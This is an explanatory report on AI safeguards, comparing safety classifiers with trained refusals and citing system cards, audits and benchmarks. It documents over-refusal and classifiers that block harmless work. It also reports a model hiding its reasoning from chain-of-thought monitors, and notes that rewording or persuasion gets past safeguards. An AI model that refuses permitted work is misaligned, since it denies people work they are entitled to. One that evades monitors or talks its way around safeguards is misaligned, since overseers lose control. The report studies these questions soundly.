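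OpenAI doesn't apply this monitor to Astra in Chat Completions, one of its developer interfaces, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. In another interface, some requests include nothing that links them to the rest of their conversation. The monitor can still send an alert about these requests, but it can't automatically pause the conversation.

Two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, followed later in September with the safeguards of their GPT-5.6 counterparts:

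| Model | Two-tier monitor | Activation classifiers | Misalignment monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI warned before the launch that the extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, even when the work had no obvious connection to cybersecurity or an agent had simply been running for a long time.

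### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The card describes the safeguards as OpenAI's strongest yet (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI again rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Because the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests it refuses. Mowshowitz reports that this only partly solved the problem.

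An outside test shows how much the classifiers can matter when that happens. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that, with the biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading screening (presumably the checks suppliers run on orders for dangerous biological material). Earlier models tested in the same way, such as GPT-6 Astra, refused much more often. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

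Every version with the full safeguards rejected the requests throughout the assessment. The classifiers apparently stopped what the early model would have answered, as a separately trained second layer should. They also made the fault harder to see from outside, because someone who tested only the finished product would have found nothing wrong.

GPT-6.2 Astra may be harder for the misalignment monitor to check. In some tests, it was better than its predecessor at hiding things from monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most, but acknowledges that monitors can still catch some sabotage when they also have access to the model's actions. OpenAI's production monitor has that access, and in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Sol, monitors with access to actions detected sabotage much better than those that read only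 the reasoning.

### Accounts, trusted users and teenagers

Some misuse becomes visible only over several conversations, so OpenAI also looks at accounts. If an account passes a set level of risk, automated systems, and sometimes a person, examine it more closely. OpenAI may then monitor the account more, block more of its requests, restrict its access to advanced capabilities, or ban it. A business that uses the API can attach an identifier to each user's traffic so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that enforcement by account is imprecise, because its automated systems may flag people doing valuable defensive work.

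Security professionals and organisations doing biological research can apply for trusted access through separate OpenAI programmes. After checking who the applicant is, OpenAI loosens some restrictions on dual-use work, but it continues monitoring and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove that a vulnerability was real when the standard safeguards were on, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a form of trusted access for defenders. Defenders write such exploits to work out which flaws to fix first, so the standard safeguards block a good deal of useful work along with the attacks. On a separate test of arbitrary cybersecurity requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue, which suggests that some safeguards still apply under trusted access.

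OpenAI trains Astra to apply stricter limits for users under 18 on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and dangerous challenges, and not to take part in romantic role-play with teenagers. ChatGPT also keeps some sensitive content from these users, suggests breaks during long sessions and gives parents tools to manage their children's use. The limits apply to anyone OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18, so they also affect adults the system mistakes for teenagers. In August 2026, OpenAI began publishing separate tests of how its models treat teenagers.

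## Which harms do classifiers cover, and which are left to the model's training?

Some products roughly divide the work, with training handling everyday harms such as insults and sexual content, and classifiers guarding against a few severe ones. But Microsoft filters everyday harms by default. Anthropic built its first constitutional classifiers to stop help with a few kinds of weapon. OpenAI has a live monitor that looks for dangerous help with biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as well as classifiers in ChatGPT for self-harm and child abuse material.

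### The case for a division

Google comes closest to stating such a policy. In its Gemini API guide, Google gives "the model's inherent safety" as its reason for leaving the adjustable filters off, and advises developers to change the settings only if their application consistently requires it.

OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 fits the same view. OpenAI ran its tests of disallowed content, such as hate and sexual material, without system-level safeguards, to check that the model's own behaviour was good enough. ChatGPT may still have other safeguards against such content. The test conversations are deliberately hard, so the scores don't show how often a typical user would get a harmful answer.

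To estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed content, OpenAI simulated its launch. It took a random sample of past ChatGPT text conversations with GPT-5.5, all from users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. Sol wrote a new version of the last answer in each conversation, and an automated grader labelled the results. From these, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with Sol would violate its harassment policy. It forecast about 70 violations per 100,000 turns for sexual content, up from 50 for GPT-5.5, and about 20 disallowed responses on mental health, down from 30. Only these last two changes passed a fairly lenient statistical test.

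The forecast covers what the model writes before any classifier acts on it. OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 in the same way and comparing the result with what GPT-5.5 had actually written. The median error was a factor of 1.2. An error of that size would put the true harassment rate between about 7 and 10 in 100,000, although errors tended to be larger for rarer violations. Sol writes only one turn of a conversation that GPT-5.5 otherwise conducted, so the simulation can't reveal harm that Sol would build up over many turns.

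Rates this low help explain why a company might leave harassment to training. Suppose a filter catches 70% of harassing answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 turns, it would block 6 harassing answers and about 1,000 harmless ones. Few companies would accept that many wrongly blocked answers to stop insults, but they might accept them to stop instructions for making a nerve agent. A more precise filter, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, would wrongly block only about 10 answers.

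### Products that don't fit

Microsoft uses classifiers for everyday harms rather than relying on training alone. It applies its default filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm to every Azure OpenAI model except Whisper, which transcribes speech.

Developers who use the same models through OpenAI's own API get at most a score for such content. Whether a classifier guards against a harm such as hate therefore depends on who sells the model as well as on the harm itself. Anthropic similarly sells one model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with different safeguards.

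ChatGPT doesn't quite fit the division either. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT automatically blocks answers that classifiers identify as going against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who aren't logged in. OpenAI describes this as one of its safeguards for people at risk of self-harm. To detect child sexual abuse material, OpenAI uses Safer, a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn, and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation (OpenAI, 2025).

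OpenAI says much less about these classifiers than about its monitor for biology and cybersecurity. The GPT-5.6 System Card gives recall for only those two subjects. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a help page about checks that can delay or withhold an answer, names the same two. Someone who read only those documents would think ChatGPT divides harms between classifiers and training more neatly than it does.

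The table compares the two layers for ten kinds of harm. Each entry in the middle column describes a check that at least one major product or public classifier has.

| Harm | Classifiers | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | Azure blocks it by default; Gemini's filter is off by default; OpenAI's endpoint only scores it | Google's main safeguard; OpenAI tests the model without filters |
| Sexual content | As for hate | As for hate, with stricter limits for teenagers in ChatGPT |
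| Self-harm | Azure blocks it by default; ChatGPT blocks some answers | OpenAI's models decline to give instructions and point to help |
| Weapons | OpenAI and Anthropic block help with biological and chemical weapons | Models refuse, or keep to general information |
| Cyberattack | OpenAI and Anthropic block high-risk help | Models refuse malicious requests but help with much dual-use work |
| Child abuse material | Gemini always blocks it; OpenAI uses classifiers and blocklists | OpenAI filters it out of training data |
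| Privacy | Azure checks prompts for attempts to identify people in images; its detector for personal information is off by default | OpenAI's models decline to find or reveal private information |
| Copyright | Azure checks answers for known text and code by default | ChatGPT declines to reproduce a whole book |
| Bad advice | Llama Guard has a category for specialised advice; the filters from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have none | OpenAI tests the quality of medical answers |
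| Encouragement of delusions | No category in any of these lists | OpenAI works on making its models respond more safely |

Classifiers offer the least protection in the last two rows. Even Llama Guard's category for specialised advice doesn't separate good advice from bad.

### Why classifiers have gaps

A classifier can recognise only the kinds of harm its developer thought to include. OpenAI trains its models not to help people find or disclose someone else's private information, and Yuan and colleagues made such information one of the four main subjects of their safety tests. But OpenAI's moderation endpoint has no category for privacy, so a polite reply that reveals a stranger's home address could score low in all 13 of its categories. Omissions like this partly explain why Llama Guard 4 missed most of the harmful requests in Zhao and colleagues' 2026 test based on AI regulations. Supplying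 a missing rule can help if someone has already written it.

Coverage also varies by language and medium. Microsoft has tested its main text filters in only eight languages. Llama Guard 4 had a low average score in Zhao and colleagues' multilingual comparison, and it may have done even worse in some languages. OpenAI's endpoint has gaps for audio and images. When an agent uses tools, the endpoint checks what the agent sends and what comes back, but not the tools' names or descriptions. The endpoint's limits may not apply to ChatGPT, because OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time.

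Some harm becomes visible only over many messages. A question that looks ordinary by itself can mean something different if the user described a plan to hurt someone an hour earlier, or in another chat last week. Azure's prompt filter would miss both cases because it checks only the latest message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how a model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT uses if a serious concern comes up later. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time.

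OpenAI tested this together with new training on how to use context. In long conversations, safe responses became 50% more common when the danger was suicide or self-harm, and 16% more common when the user might hurt someone else. When the warning signs were in an earlier chat, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which leaves some room for errors about a user's past.

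The notes give the main model more context but don't block anything, so the main model still has to respond well. That may be difficult in a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

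Harmful tone is even harder to catch with a classifier that looks for forbidden content. OpenAI gives the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. A model that responds with friendly curiosity could reinforce the belief without writing anything that counts as hate, violence or instructions for self-harm.

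Software can judge this kind of harm to some extent. In its 2026 tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used simulated users to hold long conversations with the model about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and counted violations in every reply, not just the last. It also used an automated grader in its launch simulation to find disallowed responses on mental health. A company could run a similar grader on live conversations, but the grader would have to distinguish harmful flattery from ordinary warmth, which might require reading much of the conversation.

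### The moderation scores in Raine v. OpenAI

A lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, concerns both the length of his conversations with GPT-4o and the model's tone. His family alleges in the *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's moderation technology scored every message and image over about seven months. They say it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They also allege that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, but that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. The last image Adam uploaded allegedly scored 0% for self-harm. The family also alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to flatter and validate users even in a crisis.

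OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its court filing that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described risk factors dating from years before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint included selective portions of his chats that need more context. That statement doesn't address the moderation scores.

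If the scores are accurate, the classifier detected much of the danger in the text, and the larger failure was that no action followed. Even a threshold of 0.9 would have flagged 23 messages. But anyone with the saved chats could get scores by running them through OpenAI's public endpoint, so the scores alone don't show what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that blocks are usually missed because the classifier underestimates how severe the content is. That would explain the image that allegedly scored 0%, but it fits less well with the messages that scored above 90%. The block OpenAI described applies to ChatGPT's answers, so a message in which Adam disclosed his own intentions might not have triggered it, however high the message scored.

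The family contrasts this with copyright, where they say OpenAI does stop conversations automatically. In one of their examples, ChatGPT declines to provide the text of a book. That refusal could easily have come from the model's training rather than a classifier, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI had a working classifier for copyright and chose not to use one for self-harm.

The family argues that a reasonable system would have suggested that Adam seek help, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion. Blocking alone would only end the discussion, which could leave someone alone just after they have disclosed suicidal thoughts. At that point the user needs a good reply, and possibly a person to talk to.

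### What training can do that a block can't

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models not to provide self-harm instructions, and instead to respond supportively and direct people to services such as the 988 crisis line in the United States. A classifier could trigger a fixed message with the same number, but it couldn't respond to what the person wrote.

The safe-completion training that Yuan and colleagues developed for GPT-5 applies the same idea to other subjects. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on wrongdoing, the model refused any prompt that too closely resembled a request for instructions. The new policy restricts answers that would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a practical guide. If users say they intend to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information.

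To isolate the effect of the training, Yuan and colleagues made two versions of an experimental model that differed only in that one learned to comply or refuse and the other learned safe completion. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Each of the four models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers per prompt, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

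In the controlled comparison, safe completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and dual-use prompts, and by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts, concentrating on illegal behaviour. They used their own judgement of what was safe, not OpenAI's policy:

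| Model | Training | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than the model it was paired with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. This is an advantage over a classifier that either blocks an answer or lets all of it through.

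The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks. The grading scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score, 1, and an answer that offers safety education at least 2, so a model that learns to explain and redirect will score higher almost by definition, whether or not the user finds it useful. The graders also scored helpfulness only for safe answers, so the two models' averages cover somewhat different sets of answers.

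The experimental model was slightly less safe than its refusal-trained counterpart on malicious requests about illegal acts, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. Human reviewers still judged about one in ten of GPT-5 Thinking's answers unsafe. The test used a fixed set of prompts, so it is weak evidence about persistent attackers.

A model can refuse more constructively without giving a partial answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but steers the model towards explaining it and suggesting alternatives.

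### When someone talks the model round

The basic weakness of training as a safeguard is that the model a user tries to persuade also decides whether to refuse. If the user convinces it that a harmful request is acceptable, its helpfulness makes it more likely to comply. A separate classifier can still block the answer, because it has its own weights and its only task is to judge the exchange. In Anthropic's first tests, adding classifiers cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

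OpenAI's biology tests give a rough idea of what a second layer adds, even without an elaborate jailbreak. On severe requests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol by itself gave an unsafe answer 5.7% of the time, up from 4.2% for GPT-5.5. Sol also became much less likely to refuse harmless questions about advanced biology. OpenAI's monitor, tested separately, missed 5.2% of harmful biology examples. If the two layers failed independently and both tests represented the same requests, harmful answers would get through both about 0.3% of the time:

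0.057 × 0.052 = 0.003

The real figure for a determined attacker is probably higher, because an attacker looks for requests that get past both layers. Training the layers separately makes shared failures less likely but can't rule them out, because some of the wording that gets past the main model may also get past a guard model.

The second layer also helps only with the subjects it covers. When a model gradually starts agreeing with a user's delusion, the user isn't trying to get past any safeguard, and a monitor for biology and cybersecurity isn't designed to detect the problem.

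## How often are harmless requests blocked, and how do these errors differ from over-refusal?

Almost all of a classifier's flags can be mistakes even if it flags very few harmless requests. Suppose ten of every million exchanges with a chat model are harmful, and a classifier flags 0.05% of all exchanges, the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured for Anthropic's probe-based system. It then flags 500 exchanges per million. Even if it catches all ten harmful ones, the other 490 flags are mistakes, so at least 98% of its flags are wrong, although its false-positive rate is only 490 / 999,990, or 0.049%.

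The low percentage means that ordinary users will seldom have a harmless request blocked. The high percentage matters to anyone who treats a flag as evidence against the user who triggered it, for example when deciding whether to ban an account.

The 98% figure depends on harm being very rare. If 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful, all 500 flags could be correct, but the classifier would still miss at least half of the harmful exchanges.

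*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring how often filters block harmless requests in real traffic. The team, from Microsoft and the research company Goodfire, replayed 150,454 inputs from two days of a product's traffic. Filters on both the prompt and the answer blocked 224 of them (0.149%). An automatic grader rated the prompt harmless in 178 of those cases, about four in five, but privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the conversations to check the grader. Some of the 178 blocks may also have been right, because a harmless prompt can get a harmful answer.

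### Per exchange, per session and per field

A rate per exchange understates how often a regular user meets a block. At 0.05% per exchange, the chance of at least one flag in a session of 40 exchanges is:

1 − 0.9995⁴⁰ = 0.020

The 2% figure holds only if flags are independent, and they aren't. If all the flags fell on the 1% of exchanges that concern one field, such as microbiology, the overall rate would still be 0.05%, but the rate within that field would be 5% per exchange. A 40-exchange session in that field would then have a 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, chance of at least one flag, while sessions on other subjects would have no chance of one.

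Companies also report rates in different units. In a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic reports that more than 95% of early Fable sessions had no fallback, which leaves up to 5% that did. If every session had 40 exchanges and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.13% of exchanges. That is less than three times a rate of 0.05% of exchanges, although the raw percentages differ by a factor of a hundred. A commentary on the same launch, *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 the system card*, discusses a Fable safeguard against AI development work that triggered on 0.03% of queries but affected 0.1% of organisations.

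In tests, classifiers flag some kinds of work far more often than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 triggered a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in one general index, while another tester recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well 20 models simulate an environment in text. Anthropic's safeguards stopped 41% of the items for Claude Opus 5.5 and 64% for Claude Opus 5, and over 99% of the stops on Claude models were attributed to harmful cyber content. No other company's models had any stops of this kind. The average rate for all traffic would be almost useless to a developer who builds such simulations.

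### Audits of moderation services

The largest independent audit concerns hate speech. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent over five million queries to five commercial services in 2024. They used four datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, and had access only to the scores that any customer gets. These are the false-positive rates:

| Service | ToxiGen (implicit hate, mostly machine-written) | Civil Comments (long comments) | HateXplain (short posts) | SBIC (stereotypes) |
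|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 5.6% | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4% | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% |
| Perspective (Google) | 1.2% | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% |

A classifier with a low false-positive rate in this table can still miss most harmful text. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ToxiGen texts, but it missed 75% of the hateful ones.

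The services relied heavily on words that name a group. In one test, Hartmann's team replaced the name of a majority group with that of a minority and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. The word "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the texts were harmless, so it flagged at least 185 of those 200. Other common mistakes were flagging arguments against hate speech and reclaimed slurs that people use about themselves.

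Some of these errors may be labelling mistakes in the datasets. When two of the researchers reread a sample of OpenAI's false positives, they judged about 10% to be hateful after all and were unsure about another 13%. The team also tested older products. It finished its queries in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released omni-moderation, and the Microsoft service it tested was not the current Azure filters. OpenAI still warned developers in June 2026 that its moderation model may be biased towards some demographic groups.

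*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) is a newer comparison that tests open guard models on about 200 items from each of several public benchmarks. Six general-purpose open models, asked to act as moderators, wrongly flagged an average of 33% of harmless items. Llama Guard 3 and three other guard models each wrongly flagged a smaller share, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and Google's ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four kinds of harm, missed 50.2%. Group names were still a problem for some of the general-purpose models, two of which flagged a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents.

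#### Protein design

*Lost in Moderation* covers everyday harms. For biology, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 47 sets of three protein-design tasks. The tasks in each set differ only in the target. In one set, the model has to design a molecule that binds to a common human protein, then one that binds to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then one that binds to a bacterial toxin. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

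The benchmark's most useful score is the refusal rate on the most dangerous targets minus the rate on the harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six other models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without refusing more of the dangerous tasks, so its extra refusals must have been for harmless ones.

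Weidener and colleagues count all of these as refusals, but many of Claude's were probably blocks. On a separate set of 15 requests that any safe model should refuse, every Claude refusal came back marked as filtered content. In the main test, 99.8% of Claude's refusals fell under the same generic reason, safety policy, which suggests a few stock messages more than case-by-case reasoning.

### Over-refusal in trained models

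Researchers began measuring over-refusal systematically in 2023 with XSTest (Röttger et al.). Its 250 safe prompts, which fall into ten categories, resemble unsafe ones, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts. It tested 32 models and found that those better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

Recent models have nearly solved XSTest. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent six models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets in August 2026. Two other models judged each reply, and Jordan counted it as a refusal only if both agreed. The table shows three sets of harmless prompts, and separates the model's refusals from blocks for Claude Opus 5, the only model with a substantial number of blocks:

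| | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5: blocks | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 5: refusals | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject consist of harmless prompts that models are especially likely to refuse, so these rates are poor estimates of over-refusal in everyday use and can't be compared with a flag rate of 0.05% on real traffic. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on more ordinary subjects, such as user wellbeing and bias. The Fable model can therefore be permissive on most subjects even though its classifiers make the product very restrictive on a few.

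Older figures for over-refusal also need care because many came from searching replies for stock phrases. When Jordan tried this, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate across all the prompts came out at 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. The search underestimated Opus 5's rate, at 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%, because that model declines in more conversational language.

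### The same prompts through both layers

Jordan's data separate Opus 5's own refusals from blocks by the safety classifier. A benchmark that combined the two would give Opus 5 an over-refusal rate of 23.6% on OR-Bench-Hard, although the classifier accounts for nearly three quarters of that.

The comparison is even less flattering to the classifier when it includes harmful prompts. These figures follow from Jordan's counts and percentages:

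| | Anthropic's classifier | Opus 5 itself, on prompts that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped, of prompts labelled harmless | 517 of 5,914 (9%) | about 320 of 5,397 (6%) |
| Stopped, of prompts labelled harmful | about 135 of 601 (22%) | about 436 of 466 (94%) |

The 22% isn't a fair measure of the classifier's recall, because many of the harmful prompts concern subjects such as fraud or harassment, which Anthropic handles mostly through training. The classifier's narrow purpose should also make it flag fewer harmless prompts, yet it flagged more of them than the model did. Some of those blocks are presumably deliberate, since Anthropic accepts false positives near dangerous subjects.

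For a prompt that the classifier blocked, Jordan's test can't show whether Opus 5 would have answered it. Hu and colleagues avoided that problem by first collecting answers without any filter and then applying the Azure filters to the same conversations. Trained annotators had written the 1,250 prompts for the purpose, many of them harmful, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 had answered them. All percentages are shares of the 1,250:

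| Filter on | Safe, relevant answer shown | Harmful answer shown | Blocked | Blocked although the prompt was harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt | 47.8% | 1.3% | 49.8% | 3.3% |
| Answer | 85.7% | 2.4% | 9.6% | 2.1% |
| Both | 45.8% | 1.0% | 52.1% | 5.2% |

The prompt filter cut useful answers by almost half, but only 41 of the 622 prompts it blocked were harmless. It mostly replaced good refusals of harmful prompts with a stock message. The researchers counted a polite refusal with an explanation as a useful answer, but not the stock message, and this scoring accounts for most of the loss.

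In the replay of real traffic, removing the prompt filter but keeping the answer filter reduced blocks from 224 to 172. By the automatic grader's labels, 38 fewer harmless prompts ended in a block, and about two more harmful answers reached users. That looks like a good trade for insults and sexual content, but it would be a bad one if either answer could help someone make a weapon.

Neither study reports how often a model without filters refuses the same harmless prompts that a classifier blocks, so some of the comparison below is inference from separate tests.

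### How the two errors differ

#### What sets them off

Classifiers tend to react to subject and vocabulary, as the group names in Hartmann's audit and the cyber stops in *GlobeBench* suggest. Giving a moderation model a precise rule doesn't always prevent this. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models sometimes blocked requests that merely mentioned a harmful procedure, even though the rule they were given allowed such requests.

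Alarming words can also cause trained models to make mistakes, as their difficulty with FalseReject shows. But the kind of help requested seems to affect them more. Of the prompts refused in Jordan's tests on which the labelling models agreed, 92% asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. The rest asked only for an opinion or explanation.

#### Whether it helps to explain or reword

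When a nurse adds "I'm a nurse" to a question about a fatal dose, the classifier only gets a few more words of input. Weidener and colleagues tried four other descriptions of the assistant's role on 36 of their prompts. The refusal rates of two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three other companies' models changed by 27 to 87 points. This is consistent with the idea that such framing mostly doesn't affect a classifier, but the descriptions were in the developer's instructions, not in a user's explanation of their purpose.

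An explanation doesn't always change whether a trained model refuses, either. Jordan rewrote requests to differ only in who would benefit. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no classifier blocks in these tests, refused 74.8% of the versions that would help others and 76.5% of the self-serving ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Rewording a request can get around either error, but the change that gets past a classifier can be harder to guess. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* reworded 265 refused requests for something usable as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models then consistently answered 263 of them. A user can guess that this might help, although the answer is less practical. A classifier's decision can depend on a detail that nobody would think to change. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a harmless choice between a sure option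 and a gamble. The safety filter stopped 89% of the attempts when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. The researchers couldn't find out why because the filter's output didn't include a reason.

#### Whether the user gets anything

An overcautious model can still be partly useful. Nine of the 18 leading models in *RefusalBench* often gave hedged help when the target was dangerous. A classifier normally stops the whole answer, and in an automated task the block can also disrupt later work. *fable5 classifier fpr*, a small independent test, warns that a block appears as an error in Anthropic's coding tool, and that one such error in a helper agent can halt the whole session.

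Developers can soften the effect of a block by falling back to a weaker model or by having another model rewrite the flagged answer. Hu and colleagues tried rewriting the 120 answers that the Azure filter had blocked, and 117 became safe, relevant replies. But reviewers who closely read 109 rewrites found that some answers touching on self-harm had lost the crisis-line information from the original.

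Partial answers can have causes other than the main model's caution. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) tested several assistants on harmless science questions whose answers needed numbers. ChatGPT failed more than half of them, often giving a correct image with text that was missing the numbers. The researchers suspect that something removed the numbers after the model wrote them, but they could not check this.

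#### Whether the error repeats

Re-sending a refused prompt usually doesn't get it answered. Jordan re-sent each refused prompt that wasn't from the harmful sets four more times. Under the main counting rule, between 2% and 15% of these prompts got a mixture of answers and refusals, depending on the model. Under a looser rule, the share was between 22% and 34%, so these figures are only a rough guide.

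No comparable test covers blocks. An input classifier should give almost the same score for identical text, so a question it blocks once should be blocked every time until the company changes the classifier. An exchange classifier's result can vary between attempts because the main model's answer varies.

#### Who bears the cost

Over-refusal can affect anyone who phrases a question badly, while false positives mostly affect people whose work or identity is related to a forbidden subject, such as biologists, security staff and, with the hate-speech services, members of the groups those services are meant to protect. These people encounter the error throughout the working day, and rephrasing helps only temporarily.

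Developers may also try to fix the wrong part of the system. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, describes requests about medical appointments and a job portal that failed even with the violence and self-harm filters at their loosest setting. If the model itself was refusing, loosening the filters couldn't have helped. According to a forum reply, moving the service to another region solved the problem, so the cause is unclear.

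### How wide should the margin be?

Companies that set a low threshold know they will block harmless work. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it said it had chosen a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, and that while it improved its classifiers, they would keep blocking "some benign or borderline uses."

The case for doing so rests on how much worse a miss can be than a false alarm. Hu expresses the expected cost per item as:

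*R* = (1 − *π*) × *FA* + *π* × *λ* × *Miss*

Of two general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag*, the stricter one wrongly flagged 18.6% of harmless items and missed 8.7% of harmful ones, while the laxer one wrongly flagged 9.8% and missed 54.1%. Which is better depends on the share of items that are harmful and on how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

If ten in a million exchanges are harmful, the stricter model would catch four or five more of them and wrongly flag about 88,000 more harmless ones. It is the better choice only if one miss is worse than about 19,000 false alarms. That would be an absurd judgment about an insult, but it is quite reasonable for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, especially if a false alarm only gives the user a somewhat weaker answer. False alarms can also be much rarer than in this example, since Anthropic's probe-based system flagged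 only 0.05% of real traffic.

One argument against a wide margin is that nearly everyone it affects is innocent, including many people whose work reduces the danger, such as vaccine researchers and those who repair security flaws. Extra false alarms are justified only if the classifier also catches more dangerous requests. Claude Opus 4.7's results in *RefusalBench* suggest that a product can refuse much more harmless work without stopping more of the dangerous kind. Determined attackers can keep rewording a request until it passes, whereas a researcher with a deadline is more likely to give up or switch to another company's model.

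Flag rates also don't measure the harm done when users worry about triggering a safeguard. According to the commentary on Fable's AI-development safeguard, if 3% of queries come from people with this worry, that does far more harm than the 0.03% of queries that actually trigger it. That safeguard could make answers worse without notifying the user, so any odd result might look like sabotage. Interconnects found the biology and cybersecurity filters frustratingly sensitive but defensible, partly because they notify users when they act.

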